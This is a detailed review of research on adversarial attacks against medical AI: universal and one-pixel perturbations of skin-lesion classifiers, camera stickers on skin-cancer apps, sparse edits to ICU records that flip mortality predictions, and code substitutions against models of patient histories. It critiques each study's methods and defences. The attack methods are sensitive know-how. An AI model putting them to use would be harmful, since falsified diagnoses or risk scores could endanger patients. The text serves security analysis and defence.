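All of these attacks need a new calculation for each image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested whether a single "universal" perturbation could work across images instead. Their skin data were 10,015 dermoscopy images in seven classes. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks with seven different architectures on 7,000 of the images, and the networks averaged 87.3% accuracy on the rest.

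The algorithm starts with a blank perturbation. It repeatedly picks a random training image, computes an FGSM step for it and adds that step to the perturbation, keeping the total below a size limit. In the main test, the limit was 4% of the size of an average skin image, with size measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Spread evenly, a perturbation at that limit changes each pixel value by six or seven brightness steps, which the researchers judged almost imperceptible.

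The perturbations changed the classifiers' predictions on 88% to 95% of the test images, depending on the architecture. Random perturbations of the same size changed predictions on 5% to 17%. These fooling rates count every changed prediction, including the occasional change from wrong to right.

A high fooling rate does not necessarily make an attack useful. The Inception V3 network put most of the altered images into two rare classes, one for early sun-related growths and the other for dermatofibroma, a harmless nodule shown in about 1% of the collection. Two thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so an algorithm that only has to change answers can change most of them by moving every image into a rare class. A clinic would probably soon notice that most of its patients were getting the same unusual diagnosis.

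Hirano and colleagues also made targeted perturbations, which push the classifier toward a diagnosis the attacker chooses. One of these, at half the size, made Inception V3 classify 94.4% of the test lesions as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under a random perturbation.

That control disappeared when the architecture changed. Targeted perturbations calculated on Inception V3 had essentially no effect on the other architectures, which classified about 10% of lesions as melanoma with or without the attack. Untargeted perturbations still changed about 45% of classifications on skin images, but only about 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and trained on the same medical images, but this was not enough to make the attacks transfer reliably. The 2018 patches transferred well, but only between networks of the same architecture.

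Adversarial training protected the skin classifier unevenly. After five rounds of training against universal perturbations, untargeted perturbations still changed 82.1% of its answers, down from 92.2%. The success rate of the melanoma-targeted attack fell from about 95% to about 30%.

The same three researchers then considered an attacker who has the model but no medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used 100,000 everyday photographs to calculate universal perturbations for the medical classifiers. They reasoned that fine-tuning leaves a network close to its ImageNet original, so weaknesses found with everyday photographs should also affect how it classifies moles.

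On skin images, the resulting perturbations changed about 80% of Inception V3's answers and about 70% of ResNet-50's. Targeted versions made both networks classify about 96% of lesions as melanoma or more. VGG16, an older architecture, resisted this attack: it classified 10.5% as melanoma, hardly more than under a random perturbation. (The article's text names ResNet-50 as the exception, but its table shows VGG16.)

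A skin classifier trained from random weights was less vulnerable. Even when doubled in size, the perturbation made from everyday photographs changed only 50% of its answers, while one made from medical images changed 92.7%. But this classifier was also less accurate, at 79.2% against 87.7%. On retinal scans, the two kinds of perturbation worked about equally well against networks trained from random weights, so training this way does not reliably block the attack.

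Minagi and colleagues call the method black-box with respect to the data, but concede that it needs the model's gradients. A hospital that publishes its classifier is therefore exposed even if it keeps its patients' images private. Bortsova and colleagues studied almost the reverse attack, in which the attacker has images but no model.

### Changing a single pixel

An attacker without the model or a good substitute can still learn from the target's outputs. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changing only one pixel per skin image. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and the same 10,015 dermoscopy images as Hirano and colleagues.

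Their method is an evolutionary search that needs only the probabilities the classifier returns. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search begins with 100 random candidates. It creates each new candidate by taking a random existing one and adding half the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the probability of the classifier's original answer more than the old one did. The search stops after at most 100 rounds, so one image can take roughly 10,000 queries. This took about three minutes per colour image on the researchers' own computer. The attack would be much harder against a commercial service that limited or charged for queries.

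The table gives the results of 100 attempts per class. The last column counts changes between the classes Tsai and colleagues label "normal" and those they label "disease".

| Lesion | Label | Clean cases recognised | Answers changed | Changed between normal and disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | Normal | 35% | 80 | 60 |
| Melanoma | Disease | 56% | 16 | 15 |
| Benign keratosis | Normal | 61% | 41 | 22 |
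| Actinic keratosis | Disease | 62% | 41 | 14 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Disease | 74% | 32 | 23 |
| Vascular lesion | Disease | 75% | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary mole | Normal | 95% | 4 | 1 |

Tsai and colleagues conclude that making a normal skin image look diseased is easier than the reverse, because they counted 83 changes in that direction and 61 in the other. The gap looks even wider as rates, with changes in 28% of attempts (83 of 300) against 15% (61 of 400).

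But 60 of the 83 came from dermatofibroma. Without that class the rate is 23 of 200, or 11.5%, and the easier direction is from diseased to normal. The collection contains only 115 dermatofibromas, and the researchers set aside a fifth of their images for testing. If they attacked only test images, the 100 attempts on dermatofibroma covered at most 23 different lesions.

The classifier recognised barely a third of dermatofibromas on clean images. Apart from melanoma, the classes it recognised least well were also the easiest to change, which suggests that many of the successful attacks changed the diagnosis of images already close to the decision boundary. One in 100 attempts on ordinary moles, which made up two thirds of the collection, produced a diagnosis of disease, while 15 in 100 attempts on melanomas produced a harmless diagnosis. A chest doctor the researchers interviewed considered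 only the change from diseased to normal a real danger, because a false alarm usually leads to more tests that correct it.

These figures apply to resized images, which limits what they mean for a clinic. The researchers shrank the original photographs from 600 by 450 pixels to 224 by 224 for the classifier, so each pixel they changed corresponds to more than five in the original. Shrinking would usually blend a single altered pixel in the original file with its neighbours and weaken the change. An attacker would have to alter a small block of pixels instead, or get access to the image after the software has resized it.

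A single pixel also makes up less of a larger image. The original one-pixel attack used everyday photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, where one pixel is about 0.1% of the image. At 224 by 224, it is 0.002%. The success rate would probably fall further at higher resolutions, but Tsai and colleagues tested only one input size.

They suggest that a faulty instrument could produce such an image by accident. This is possible, but their success rates don't show how likely it is, because the search tests thousands of candidates chosen to do harm. A faulty sensor would produce one arbitrary combination of position and colour out of about 842 billion.

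More recent work has also found skin classifiers vulnerable to attackers who can't see their internals. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) report that three black-box methods reliably reduced the performance of state-of-the-art convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50.

### Changes in front of the camera

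An attacker who cannot alter the digital file can still influence the picture through changes such as turning the camera, moving closer or changing the light. Doctors and patients also make these changes by accident, so it is easy to confuse ordinary fragility with the worst case an attacker can find by searching. Ordinary fragility is how often a classifier goes wrong under the variation of normal use.

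Suppose a classifier recognises a particular melanoma from 34 of 36 camera angles and misses it from the other two. A nurse who holds the camera at a random angle will get a wrong answer about 6% of the time, but an attacker who can try every angle and see the results will always find one that fails. The share of lesions with at least one bad angle measures the attacker's success, and it can rise but not fall as researchers try more angles.

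Random changes to pixels do far less harm than calculated ones of the same size. The gap may be narrower for angle, zoom and lighting, because there are far fewer settings to search and many of them occur in ordinary use.

There is fairly strong evidence that skin classifiers are fragile under ordinary variation in images. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) tested networks on artificially altered images and on several photographs of the same lesions. Every architecture was brittle on both sets. Three methods for making the networks more robust helped noticeably with the artificial changes but only a little with the repeat photographs, which better reflect clinical use. A systematic review, *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning* (2022), reports that classifiers are also sensitive to the device, lighting and background, and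 that smartphone photographs are especially difficult because their zoom and perspective vary widely.

Ink on the skin might also mislead a classifier. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), annotators checked every image in a public collection from 2019 and outlined black, purple, green, red and blue ink marks, some of them on the lesion itself. They did this to help software find the marks, and did not test whether ink misleads a classifier. Dermatologists already see ink in ordinary images, so a mark that an attacker drew on a patient's skin might not arouse suspicion by itself.

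A more deliberate method is to put a sticker on the camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) introduced this attack against classifiers of everyday objects, using a pattern of six dots. The dots raised the error rate less than digital attacks usually do, because the attacker could use only colours and shapes that could be printed on a sticker. The fooling rate was much higher when the dots did not have to be printable or inconspicuous.

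In 2025 another group applied the method to publicly available skin-cancer apps. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* reports that attacks using transparent stickers on phone cameras had success rates of 50% to 80% across the apps, and that images of melanoma were easier to attack than images of moles in every app. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks*, the team tested three apps and did not need access to their code.

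This is a more realistic test than the digital patches of 2018. The attacker still needs to get hold of the phone, and the success rates are well below the 100% of the white-box experiments. But a sticker needs no new calculation for each photograph, and its effect could be hard to notice from the results. If the sticker pushed every answer towards "benign", the app would still be right about ordinary moles, and the user would see nothing unusual until the app missed a melanoma.

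## Attacks on a model that predicts death in intensive care

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, a paper for the KDD conference on data mining, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that uses hospital measurements to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They intended the attack as a screening tool rather than a model of criminal behaviour. It would find the entries in a patient's record where a small error would change the prediction most, so that doctors and nurses could check those entries more carefully.

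Each record in this experiment has only 912 values, and each value has a name, a unit and a normal range. An attack can't rely on a huge number of tiny changes, as it can with an image, so it has to make larger changes or find the values the model is most sensitive to.

### The records and the network

The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database covering more than 45,000 anonymised patients treated in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Sun and colleagues extracted 37,559 series, each with 19 measurements over 48 hours. Six are vital signs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The other thirteen are laboratory values, such as sodium, glucose, lactate, creatinine and the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO2). The patient died in 4,153 of the series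 (11.1%).

Real records have gaps, errors and different lengths, so the group cleaned them first. They filled each missing value with the patient's own average for that measurement. They then removed outliers and usually replaced them with the preceding value. An outlier was any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) below the lower quartile or above the upper one. They cut long series to the last 48 hours and padded short ones at the start with a placeholder. Finally, they rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1.

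The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences. It reads the record one hour at a time and carries a memory forward. At hour $t$ it updates the memory $c$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. The network computes the new content and both gates from the current measurements and its own previous output. Gate values lie between 0 and 1. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of a stored value remains after ten hours and 1.5% after forty. At 0.99, 67% remains after forty hours. Training sets the parameters that control the gates, so the network can keep some information much longer than the rest.

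Sun and colleagues built a model with an LSTM layer of 128 units, a second layer of 32, and two outputs, one for survival and one for death. They trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivors but tested it on the original mixture. Its AUROC was 0.909. Recall, the share of actual deaths that the model predicted, was 0.81, and precision, the share of predicted deaths that happened, was 0.41.

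Applied to all the series, these rates mean the model predicted about 3,350 of the 4,153 deaths and missed about 800. It also predicted death for about 4,800 patients who survived, so nearly six in ten of its warnings were false. The balanced training largely explains the false warnings. If the model's outputs were accurate for a population in which half the patients die, an output of 50% would correspond to a true risk of only about 11% in the real patient population. "Predicted death" therefore means little more than an above-average risk, and the attack has to push patients across that threshold.

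### How the attack chooses a few entries

PGD limits the change to each pixel but lets the attacker change every pixel. Sun and colleagues did not want this for medical records. Changing many entries together could alter the structure of a record and suggest illnesses that the patient does not have, such as a new combination of hypertension and heart failure. They therefore wanted attacks that change only a few entries, and looked for the altered record $\tilde{X}$ that solves

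$$\min_{\tilde{X}}\;\max\big\{Z_{y}(\tilde{X}) - Z_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{X}),\,-\kappa\big\} + \lambda\,\lVert\tilde{X}-X\rVert_1$$

$X$ is the original record, $Z_y$ is the network's score for its original answer, and $Z_{\tilde{y}}$ is its score for the answer the attacker wants. The network then converts these scores into probabilities. If survival scores 2 and death scores −1, the gap is 3, and the attacker tries to reduce it. $\kappa$ can be set to require a lead for the new answer, but researchers commonly set it to 0, so the first term stops falling once the two scores are equal.

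The last term is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes. Because of this penalty, an entry is worth changing only if one unit of change narrows the gap by more than $\lambda$.

A small example shows why the L1 penalty keeps the number of changes small. Suppose the attacker has to close a gap of 0.3, and a unit change in sodium closes it by 3 while a unit change in glucose closes it by 1. Changing sodium alone by 0.1 is enough, and gives an L1 penalty of 0.1. Any use of glucose raises the penalty, because glucose closes only a third as much of the gap for the same size of change. With a penalty on the *squares* of the changes, the best solution would be to change sodium by 0.09 and glucose by 0.03. The first small change to any entry adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, so the solution spreads over many entries.

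The computer solves the problem with a loop called iterative soft thresholding. In each round it takes a gradient step that narrows the gap between the scores, then reduces every change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. If $a$ is the change to one entry and $\tau$ is the threshold, the reduction is

$$S_{\tau}(a) = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\tau,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.01, a change of −0.04 to creatinine becomes −0.03, while a change of +0.006 to glucose disappears. An entry stays altered only if the gradient keeps moving it in the same direction by more than the threshold removes. The paper's formula applies the threshold to the record itself, which would shrink every measurement towards zero. The text instead describes shrinking the deviation from the original record, which is presumably what the researchers ran.

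The loop stops as soon as the prediction changes. The researchers ran it with a range of values for $\lambda$, which gave several candidate records per patient, and kept the one with the lowest distance score:

$$D = \sqrt{\text{MAP}^2 + \beta\cdot\text{PP}^2}$$

MAP is the largest change to any entry, and PP is the share of entries changed. The paper sets $\beta$ to 2 to give more weight to changing few entries than to keeping each change small.

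That setting hardly achieves their aim. A record with 3% of its entries changed (27) and a largest change of 0.15 scores √(0.0225 + 0.0018), or about 0.156, nearly all of it from the largest change. A record with 8% of its entries changed (73) and a largest change of 0.10 scores 0.151, so the researchers' rule would select it over the sparser one.

### How many predictions changed

Sun and colleagues attacked only records that the model had classified correctly. For more than half of the patients predicted to survive, the attack changed the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the record, or about 27 of its 912 entries (19 × 48), each by less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report an average change below 0.02, which probably refers only to the altered entries, since the average over all 912 could be at most about 0.0045.

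The paper does not give these numbers in clinical units, but its cleaning steps allow an estimate. Removing outliers leaves a range at most about four interquartile ranges wide, so a change of 0.15 is at most about 0.6 of an interquartile range. If the middle half of the sodium values lies between 136 and 141 mmol/L, the full range is about 20 mmol/L, the largest change is 3 mmol/L, and a change of 0.02 is 0.4 mmol/L. Laboratories usually report sodium in whole numbers, so many of the smaller changes could not appear in a report.

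This estimate depends on how the researchers treated the placeholder. They rescaled the data after padding but do not say whether they excluded the placeholder when they calculated each measurement's minimum. If it was zero and they included it, the sodium range would run from 0 to almost 150, and a change of 0.15 would be about 22 mmol/L, which any doctor would notice.

The loop stops at the first success, so the altered records lie just across the decision boundary. The 2018 attacks on chest X-rays went far past it, which probably helped them transfer to other models. Sun and colleagues used the model's own gradients and did not test whether their altered records misled a second model.

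Sun and colleagues also report no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the search and how much from patients whose predicted risk was already close to the decision boundary. For such patients, a small change in the data can flip the answer of any model that turns a risk into a yes or no, and Sun and colleagues say that these patients are especially easy to flip. The image experiments had random or natural controls that separated the two effects.

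Another difficulty, which mostly does not arise with images, is that altering a health record can change which prediction is correct. A photograph with faint noise still shows the same mole, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. But a record with a higher PaCO2 describes a patient who is breathing less effectively, and a higher estimated risk might be correct for that patient. The altered prediction is wrong only because the record is wrong. This suits the researchers' practical aim of finding which false entries would matter most, but it weakens the result as evidence that the network itself is defective.

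Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The paper shows this in graphs but gives no summary figure. One plausible reason is that dying patients often have several abnormal measurements, so normalising one or two still leaves plenty of evidence that the patient is in danger.

This harder direction is also more dangerous for the patient, because false reassurance could delay treatment. A false prediction of death would add to warnings that were already mostly false. It would waste staff time and could distress a family, but it would also tend to bring someone to the bedside.

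### The most susceptible measurements

To find weak points across all patients, the group calculated a susceptibility score for each measurement at each hour. They multiplied the largest change that the attack made there in any patient by the share of patients in whom it made a change:

$$S_{ij} = \max_k |\Delta_{ijk}| \times \frac{\#\{k:\Delta_{ijk}\neq 0\}}{n}$$

$\Delta_{ijk}$ is the change at hour $i$ to measurement $j$ in patient $k$, and $n$ is the number of patients. If the attack changed PaCO2 at the last hour in 20% of patients, and the largest change was 0.5, the score for that hour would be 0.1. Adding the scores over all 48 hours gives a total for each measurement. The table shows the five highest totals in each direction.

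| Rank | Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | PaCO2 | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

Albumin tied with pH in the second list. Body temperature ranked last for changing a prediction from death to survival and second to last for the reverse, just above diastolic blood pressure. The top five scores in the first list each have a spread of 0.12 to 0.15, so their exact order means little. Creatinine and sodium lead the second list more clearly.

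The score has a weakness, because it rises both when the attack changes a measurement often and when the change needed is large. The model is probably sensitive to a measurement that the attack changes often, but a measurement that needs a large change is less fragile. The maximum change also depends on a single patient. Suppose the attack changes two measurements in 10% of patients, by 0.05 each time, except that it changes one of them by 0.6 in one patient. That measurement's score is then twelve times the other's. The researchers also calculated the average change, which one unusual case affects less, but did not use it for the ranking.

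The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. PaCO2, albumin and glucose at the last hour were the most susceptible to attacks that turned a prediction of survival into one of death, although breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were more susceptible at earlier hours. In the two patients the paper describes in detail, overestimating sodium several hours before the end pushed the prediction towards survival, while overestimating it at the last hour pushed the prediction towards death. The network may therefore have responded more to a rise in sodium than to its level.

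The result for creatinine is more puzzling. The kidneys remove this waste product from the blood, so a high level usually means that they are failing. Yet in the example patient whose prediction the attack changed from survival to death, the harmful change was a decrease in creatinine. Sun and colleagues call the opposite direction in the other patient consistent with intuition, but clinicians would usually expect the reverse. The network may have learned something real, since low creatinine can reflect muscle loss after a long illness. It may also have learned an accident of the data, and the attack doesn't show which.

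The more recent *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a test for software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test adds random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at every time step, leaves blood pressure and the other circulatory measurements unchanged, and records how much the recommendations change on average. Large changes count against the software, based on the clinical judgement that its advice should follow the state of the circulation. The test measures sensitivity to typical errors rather than the worst-case errors that Sun and colleagues search for. It also would not transfer directly to a mortality model, whose predictions should be able to change with kidney function.

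Sun and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their scores to decide how often to repeat expensive laboratory tests. A hospital would also need to know how often each measurement is wrong, because a very sensitive entry that the laboratory almost never gets wrong may need less checking than a moderately sensitive one with frequent errors. They did not examine whether repeating tests according to the scores improved predictions or care.

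### Changes to values that nobody measured

Many of the 912 entries were padding. The median series was 32 hours long, so at least half of the series began with 16 or more hours of padding. For a patient with exactly 32 hours of data, 304 entries are padding, and 27 changes amount to 4.4% of the remaining 608 entries, compared with 3% of all 912.

The researchers call the placeholder a "masking value", which suggests that the network skipped the padded hours. If it did, the gradient there would be zero and the attack could not use those hours. This would also partly explain why the changes are concentrated in recent hours, since many patients have no data in the early ones. The researchers attribute the concentration to the way an LSTM remembers and forgets. If the network did not skip the padding, the attack could have inserted a sodium level at an hour before the patient's record began.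 The paper describes no step that excludes padded entries from the attack.

It also does not describe an attack that excludes imputed entries, which the researchers filled in with an average. Monitors record heart rate continuously, but a laboratory might measure lactate only three times in two days. The other 45 hourly entries would then all contain the average of those three measurements. The attack could raise one of those entries and leave its neighbours unchanged, although no one could produce that record by altering a laboratory result.

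Suppose an attacker instead changed the hospital's own records, raising one of the three lactate results by 0.15 on the scaled range. The average would rise by 0.05, and the cleaning software would copy that increase into all 45 imputed entries, so one false entry would change 46 of the model's inputs. The reported 27 changes might therefore be impossible to make through the record, while a different attack might need only one or two false results. The experiment altered the data after cleaning, so it doesn't show whether imputation makes attacks harder or easier overall. The outlier filter would also remove an extreme false value before it reached the model, as it would a genuine extreme value from a very sick patient.

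The gaps also contain information. *How Deep is your Guess?* (2024), a study of methods for filling them, points out that values in clinical series are mostly not missing at random and that the gaps follow clinical practice. Doctors are more likely to order a lactate test for a patient who looks unwell, for example. Filling every gap with an average hides this pattern. If a model uses the gaps as input, an attacker can manipulate them too. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used them as the trigger for a backdoor.

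### Measurements that have to agree with each other

Even a value within its normal range can look wrong beside the others. The clearest case is the chemistry of carbon dioxide in the blood, which links three of the 19 measurements:

$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{[\text{HCO}_3^-]}{0.03\times \text{PaCO2}}$$

When bicarbonate ($\text{HCO}_3^-$) is 24 mmol/L and PaCO2 is 40 mmHg, the fraction is 20 and the pH is 7.40. If PaCO2 rises to 50 while bicarbonate stays the same, the fraction falls to 16 and the pH to about 7.30. A record with a PaCO2 of 50, a bicarbonate of 24 and a pH of 7.40 is therefore inconsistent, and simple software could flag it.

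Such a check would catch the larger changes in this experiment more often than the smaller ones. If the scaled range for PaCO2 covers 40 mmHg, a change of 0.15 is 6 mmHg and should lower the pH to about 7.34. A change of 0.02 is less than 1 mmHg and lowers the pH by less than 0.01, which is lost in rounding. Real records also contain inconsistencies without any attack, because laboratories may measure bicarbonate in a different blood sample from a different time, and averaging adds more. A check strict enough to catch small changes would therefore raise many false alarms.

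Sun and colleagues' objective does not include this relation or any other, and they state that they placed no strict constraints on the attack. Their rankings suggest that the attack often did not preserve links between measurements. Urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, usually rises and falls with creatinine. In the ranking for attacks that changed the prediction from death to survival, creatinine came first and urea nitrogen second to last. A doctor who saw creatinine improve while urea nitrogen stayed high might well ask for another sample.

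Later attacks on intensive-care models have only partly addressed plausibility. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) attacks a mortality model built on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The model reads averages over 24 hours instead of an hourly series. The attack picks some of a patient's measurements at random, replaces each with a value drawn from that measurement's distribution in other patients, and runs the model again. It repeats this until the prediction changes, up to 100 times, and needs no gradients.

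Each new value is therefore one that real patients have, but the combination of values may not be. The inputs include systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, and drawing them separately can put the diastolic pressure above the systolic, which is impossible. Flek and colleagues broke the links between measurements on purpose, because they wanted to train models to rely more on those links. Their method would pass a check of each value alone but could fail badly on a check of the whole record.

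In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) set medical limits on the false values. Their attacker intercepts data on its way from a sensor to an app and can read the patient's other measurements to choose a false value that fits them. For a MIMIC-IV mortality model with an AUROC of 0.87, the attacker altered only the pacemaker rate, setting it between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The group considers these rates physiologically plausible, but the highest rate recorded in the data was 130, so a simple rule that flagged anything above 130 would catch every altered value. Their attack on a sepsis model was less conspicuous because it used false heart rates of 120 to 140, which are common in very sick patients. They measured how well detection software found the altered mortality records, but not how often the alterations changed the mortality prediction.

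Other constrained attacks have used simpler medical data. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports attacks on a model that predicts death from 50 answers to a health survey. The altered answers passed an initial check of physiological bounds in 41 of 42 combinations of attack method and perturbation budget. Survey answers have no hourly sequence or blood gases, so this result is weak evidence about intensive-care records. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced attacks on coded histories, which must meet different constraints.

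Defenders can also look for contradictions without writing down every rule. In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues proposed a detector for altered time-series records that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on genuine records tends to rebuild unusual combinations of values poorly, so software can flag records with large reconstruction errors.

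Constraints make an attack harder, but there is no good reason to think they make it impossible. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which presents a general method for data whose features must obey rules, found that such rules significantly hindered attacks that ignored them, but that attacks designed around the rules still succeeded. In the blood-gas example, an attacker who raises PaCO2 to 50 can also lower the pH to 7.30, which takes one more false entry. Both changes are signs of failing breathing, so the second might even help push the prediction towards death. The record would then be consistent, and a doctor could detect the false entries only by examining the patient or taking a new blood sample.

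## Attacks on models that read coded patient histories

A diagnosis code, such as 250.00 for type 2 diabetes in the International Classification of Diseases, ninth revision (ICD-9), is either present in a patient's history or absent. An attacker can choose how much to change a sodium result, but to mislead a model that reads diagnosis codes, they have to add a code, delete one, or replace one with another.

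A coded history is a sequence of visits, each with an unordered set of codes for diagnoses and often for drugs and procedures. A model can read each visit as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for every code in use. One of the datasets below contains 8,692 codes but only about four per visit, so nearly every entry is 0. PGD would fill such a list with small fractions that correspond to no possible record, and rounding them to whole numbers would usually restore the original history.

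The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of whole edits. With 85 editable codes, ten possible substitutes for each and exactly five substitutions, there are about three trillion possible altered histories.

### A single substitution in an invented history

In an invented example, a simple model estimates the risk of heart failure for a patient with three visits. The model gives each code a weight and halves it for every later visit. It adds the results to a baseline of −2.3 and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. This patient's total is 0.4, which gives a probability of 60%. This is above the threshold of 50%, so the model predicts heart failure.

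| Visit | Code | Adds to the score | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure (401.9) | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | Type 2 diabetes (250.00) | 0.5 | 48% |
| 3 | Chronic airway obstruction (496) | 1.2 | 31% |
| 3 | Shortness of breath (786.05) | 0.8 | 40% |

An attacker who sees only the probabilities can produce the last column by submitting the history four more times, leaving out one code each time. The airway code matters most. An attacker who may substitute codes but not delete them could try replacing the airway code with each of three related lung diagnoses. Obstructive chronic bronchitis (491.20) has a weight of 1.0 and gives a probability of 55%. Emphysema (492.8), with a weight of 0.9, gives 52%. "Other chronic bronchitis" (491.8) has a weight of 0.5, which lowers the probability to 43%, so the model predicts no heart failure.

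The attack works because the model gives very different weights to diagnoses that are close in meaning. This can easily happen in a real model when one of the codes is rare in the training data.

### LAVA and the model's attention

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, by An, Xiao and colleagues, introduced LAVA, a method for choosing which codes to change. LAVA uses a saliency map and attention to pick a code at a particular visit. The saliency map scores each possible change by how strongly the model's output should respond to it. Attention is a mechanism in some networks that gives more weight to certain visits or codes than to others. LAVA aims to make as few changes as possible and keep them hard to detect. It needs the model's gradients, so in its strongest form it is a white-box attack.

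An and colleagues measured the damage by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation ranks patients from highest to lowest predicted risk and, for each patient who has the outcome, finds the share of patients up to and including that one who have it. AUPR is roughly the average of those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, but a random ranking gives about the share of all patients who have the outcome, not 0.5 as with AUROC.

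LAVA reduced the AUPR of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. If 10% of patients had the outcome, a random ranking would score about 0.10 and a fully reversed one about 0.05, so the attacked models would have done worse than guessing. If only 5% had it, a random ranking would score about 0.05, and the attacked models would still have done slightly better than guessing.

An and colleagues do not name the outcome in their abstract. Several of the works they cite concern heart failure, so that may be the outcome, but it would be wrong to cite the result as an attack on a mortality model.

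Another group did use LAVA on a mortality model. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a network called Retain on MIMIC-III to predict death. Retain goes through a history from the latest visit backwards and uses attention first to weigh the visits and then the codes within them. LAVA lowered its accuracy from 81% to 43%. A second Retain model, which predicted high blood pressure from examinations and tests, fell from 73% to 44%. (Watson and Al Moubayed also describe the original LAVA result as a fall in *accuracy* from 50% to 8%, which confuses accuracy with AUPR.)

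They then trained a small network to recognise the altered records. Its inputs were SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of a record contributed to the prediction. It correctly classified 77% of the MIMIC-III records and 81% of the others. If it were 77% accurate on both genuine and altered records, it would raise about 230 false alarms in a set of 1,000 records with one altered.

### MedAttacker and the model's outputs

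Companies that sell risk predictions as an online service have no reason to publish their models' gradients, so *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) introduced an attack that needs only the model's risk scores.

The attack first gives the model the first visit alone, then the first two, and so on, recording how much each added visit changes the score. It also removes each code in turn, as in the invented example. It uses these results to set starting probabilities for randomly choosing a visit and then a code within that visit. It tries up to ten substitutes for the code from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the score most.

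The attack then uses reinforcement learning, with the change in the score as the reward. Positions that led to large rewards become more likely to be chosen in the next attempt, and an early substitution also gets some credit for the rewards that follow it. This random choice of positions lets the attack find combinations that it would miss if it always changed the codes in order of their individual effect.

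Ye and colleagues used insurance claims from patients with and without heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. A quarter of the patients in each dataset had the disease. Histories averaged about 40 visits and 164 to 193 codes, depending on the dataset. In the main test, the attack could change codes in only 20 visits and make at most five substitutions, so it altered at most about 3% of the codes.

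The table gives the share of all test patients whose prediction the attack changed from right to wrong, which equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points. HiTANet is a network that gives particular weight to the timing of visits, and SAnD is a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models.

| Disease | HiTANet | Retain | SAnD | Average | Average with random substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
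| Heart failure | 23.1% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| Kidney disease | 21.9% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| Dementia | 26.8% | 14.7% | 4.4% | 15.3% | 1.2% |

These rates are far below the 100% of white-box attacks on images, but the random control shows that the search accounts for most of the attack's success. Reinforcement learning itself added little, since a simpler method that Ye and colleagues adapted from attacks on text averaged 10.5%, 14.3% and 14.9% on the three datasets. Choosing the substitute well mattered more. When the attack picked substitutes at random, its success rate against HiTANet on heart failure fell from 23.1% to 18.0%.

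Attacks on the same model also succeeded more often when the attacker had more access. Raising the limit from five substitutions to fifteen increased the success rate to 30.5%. Allowing edits to 40 visits instead of 20, with the limit still at five substitutions, increased it to 31.3%. A hospital or insurer might therefore gain as much protection from restricting who can edit old visits as from limiting the number of edits.

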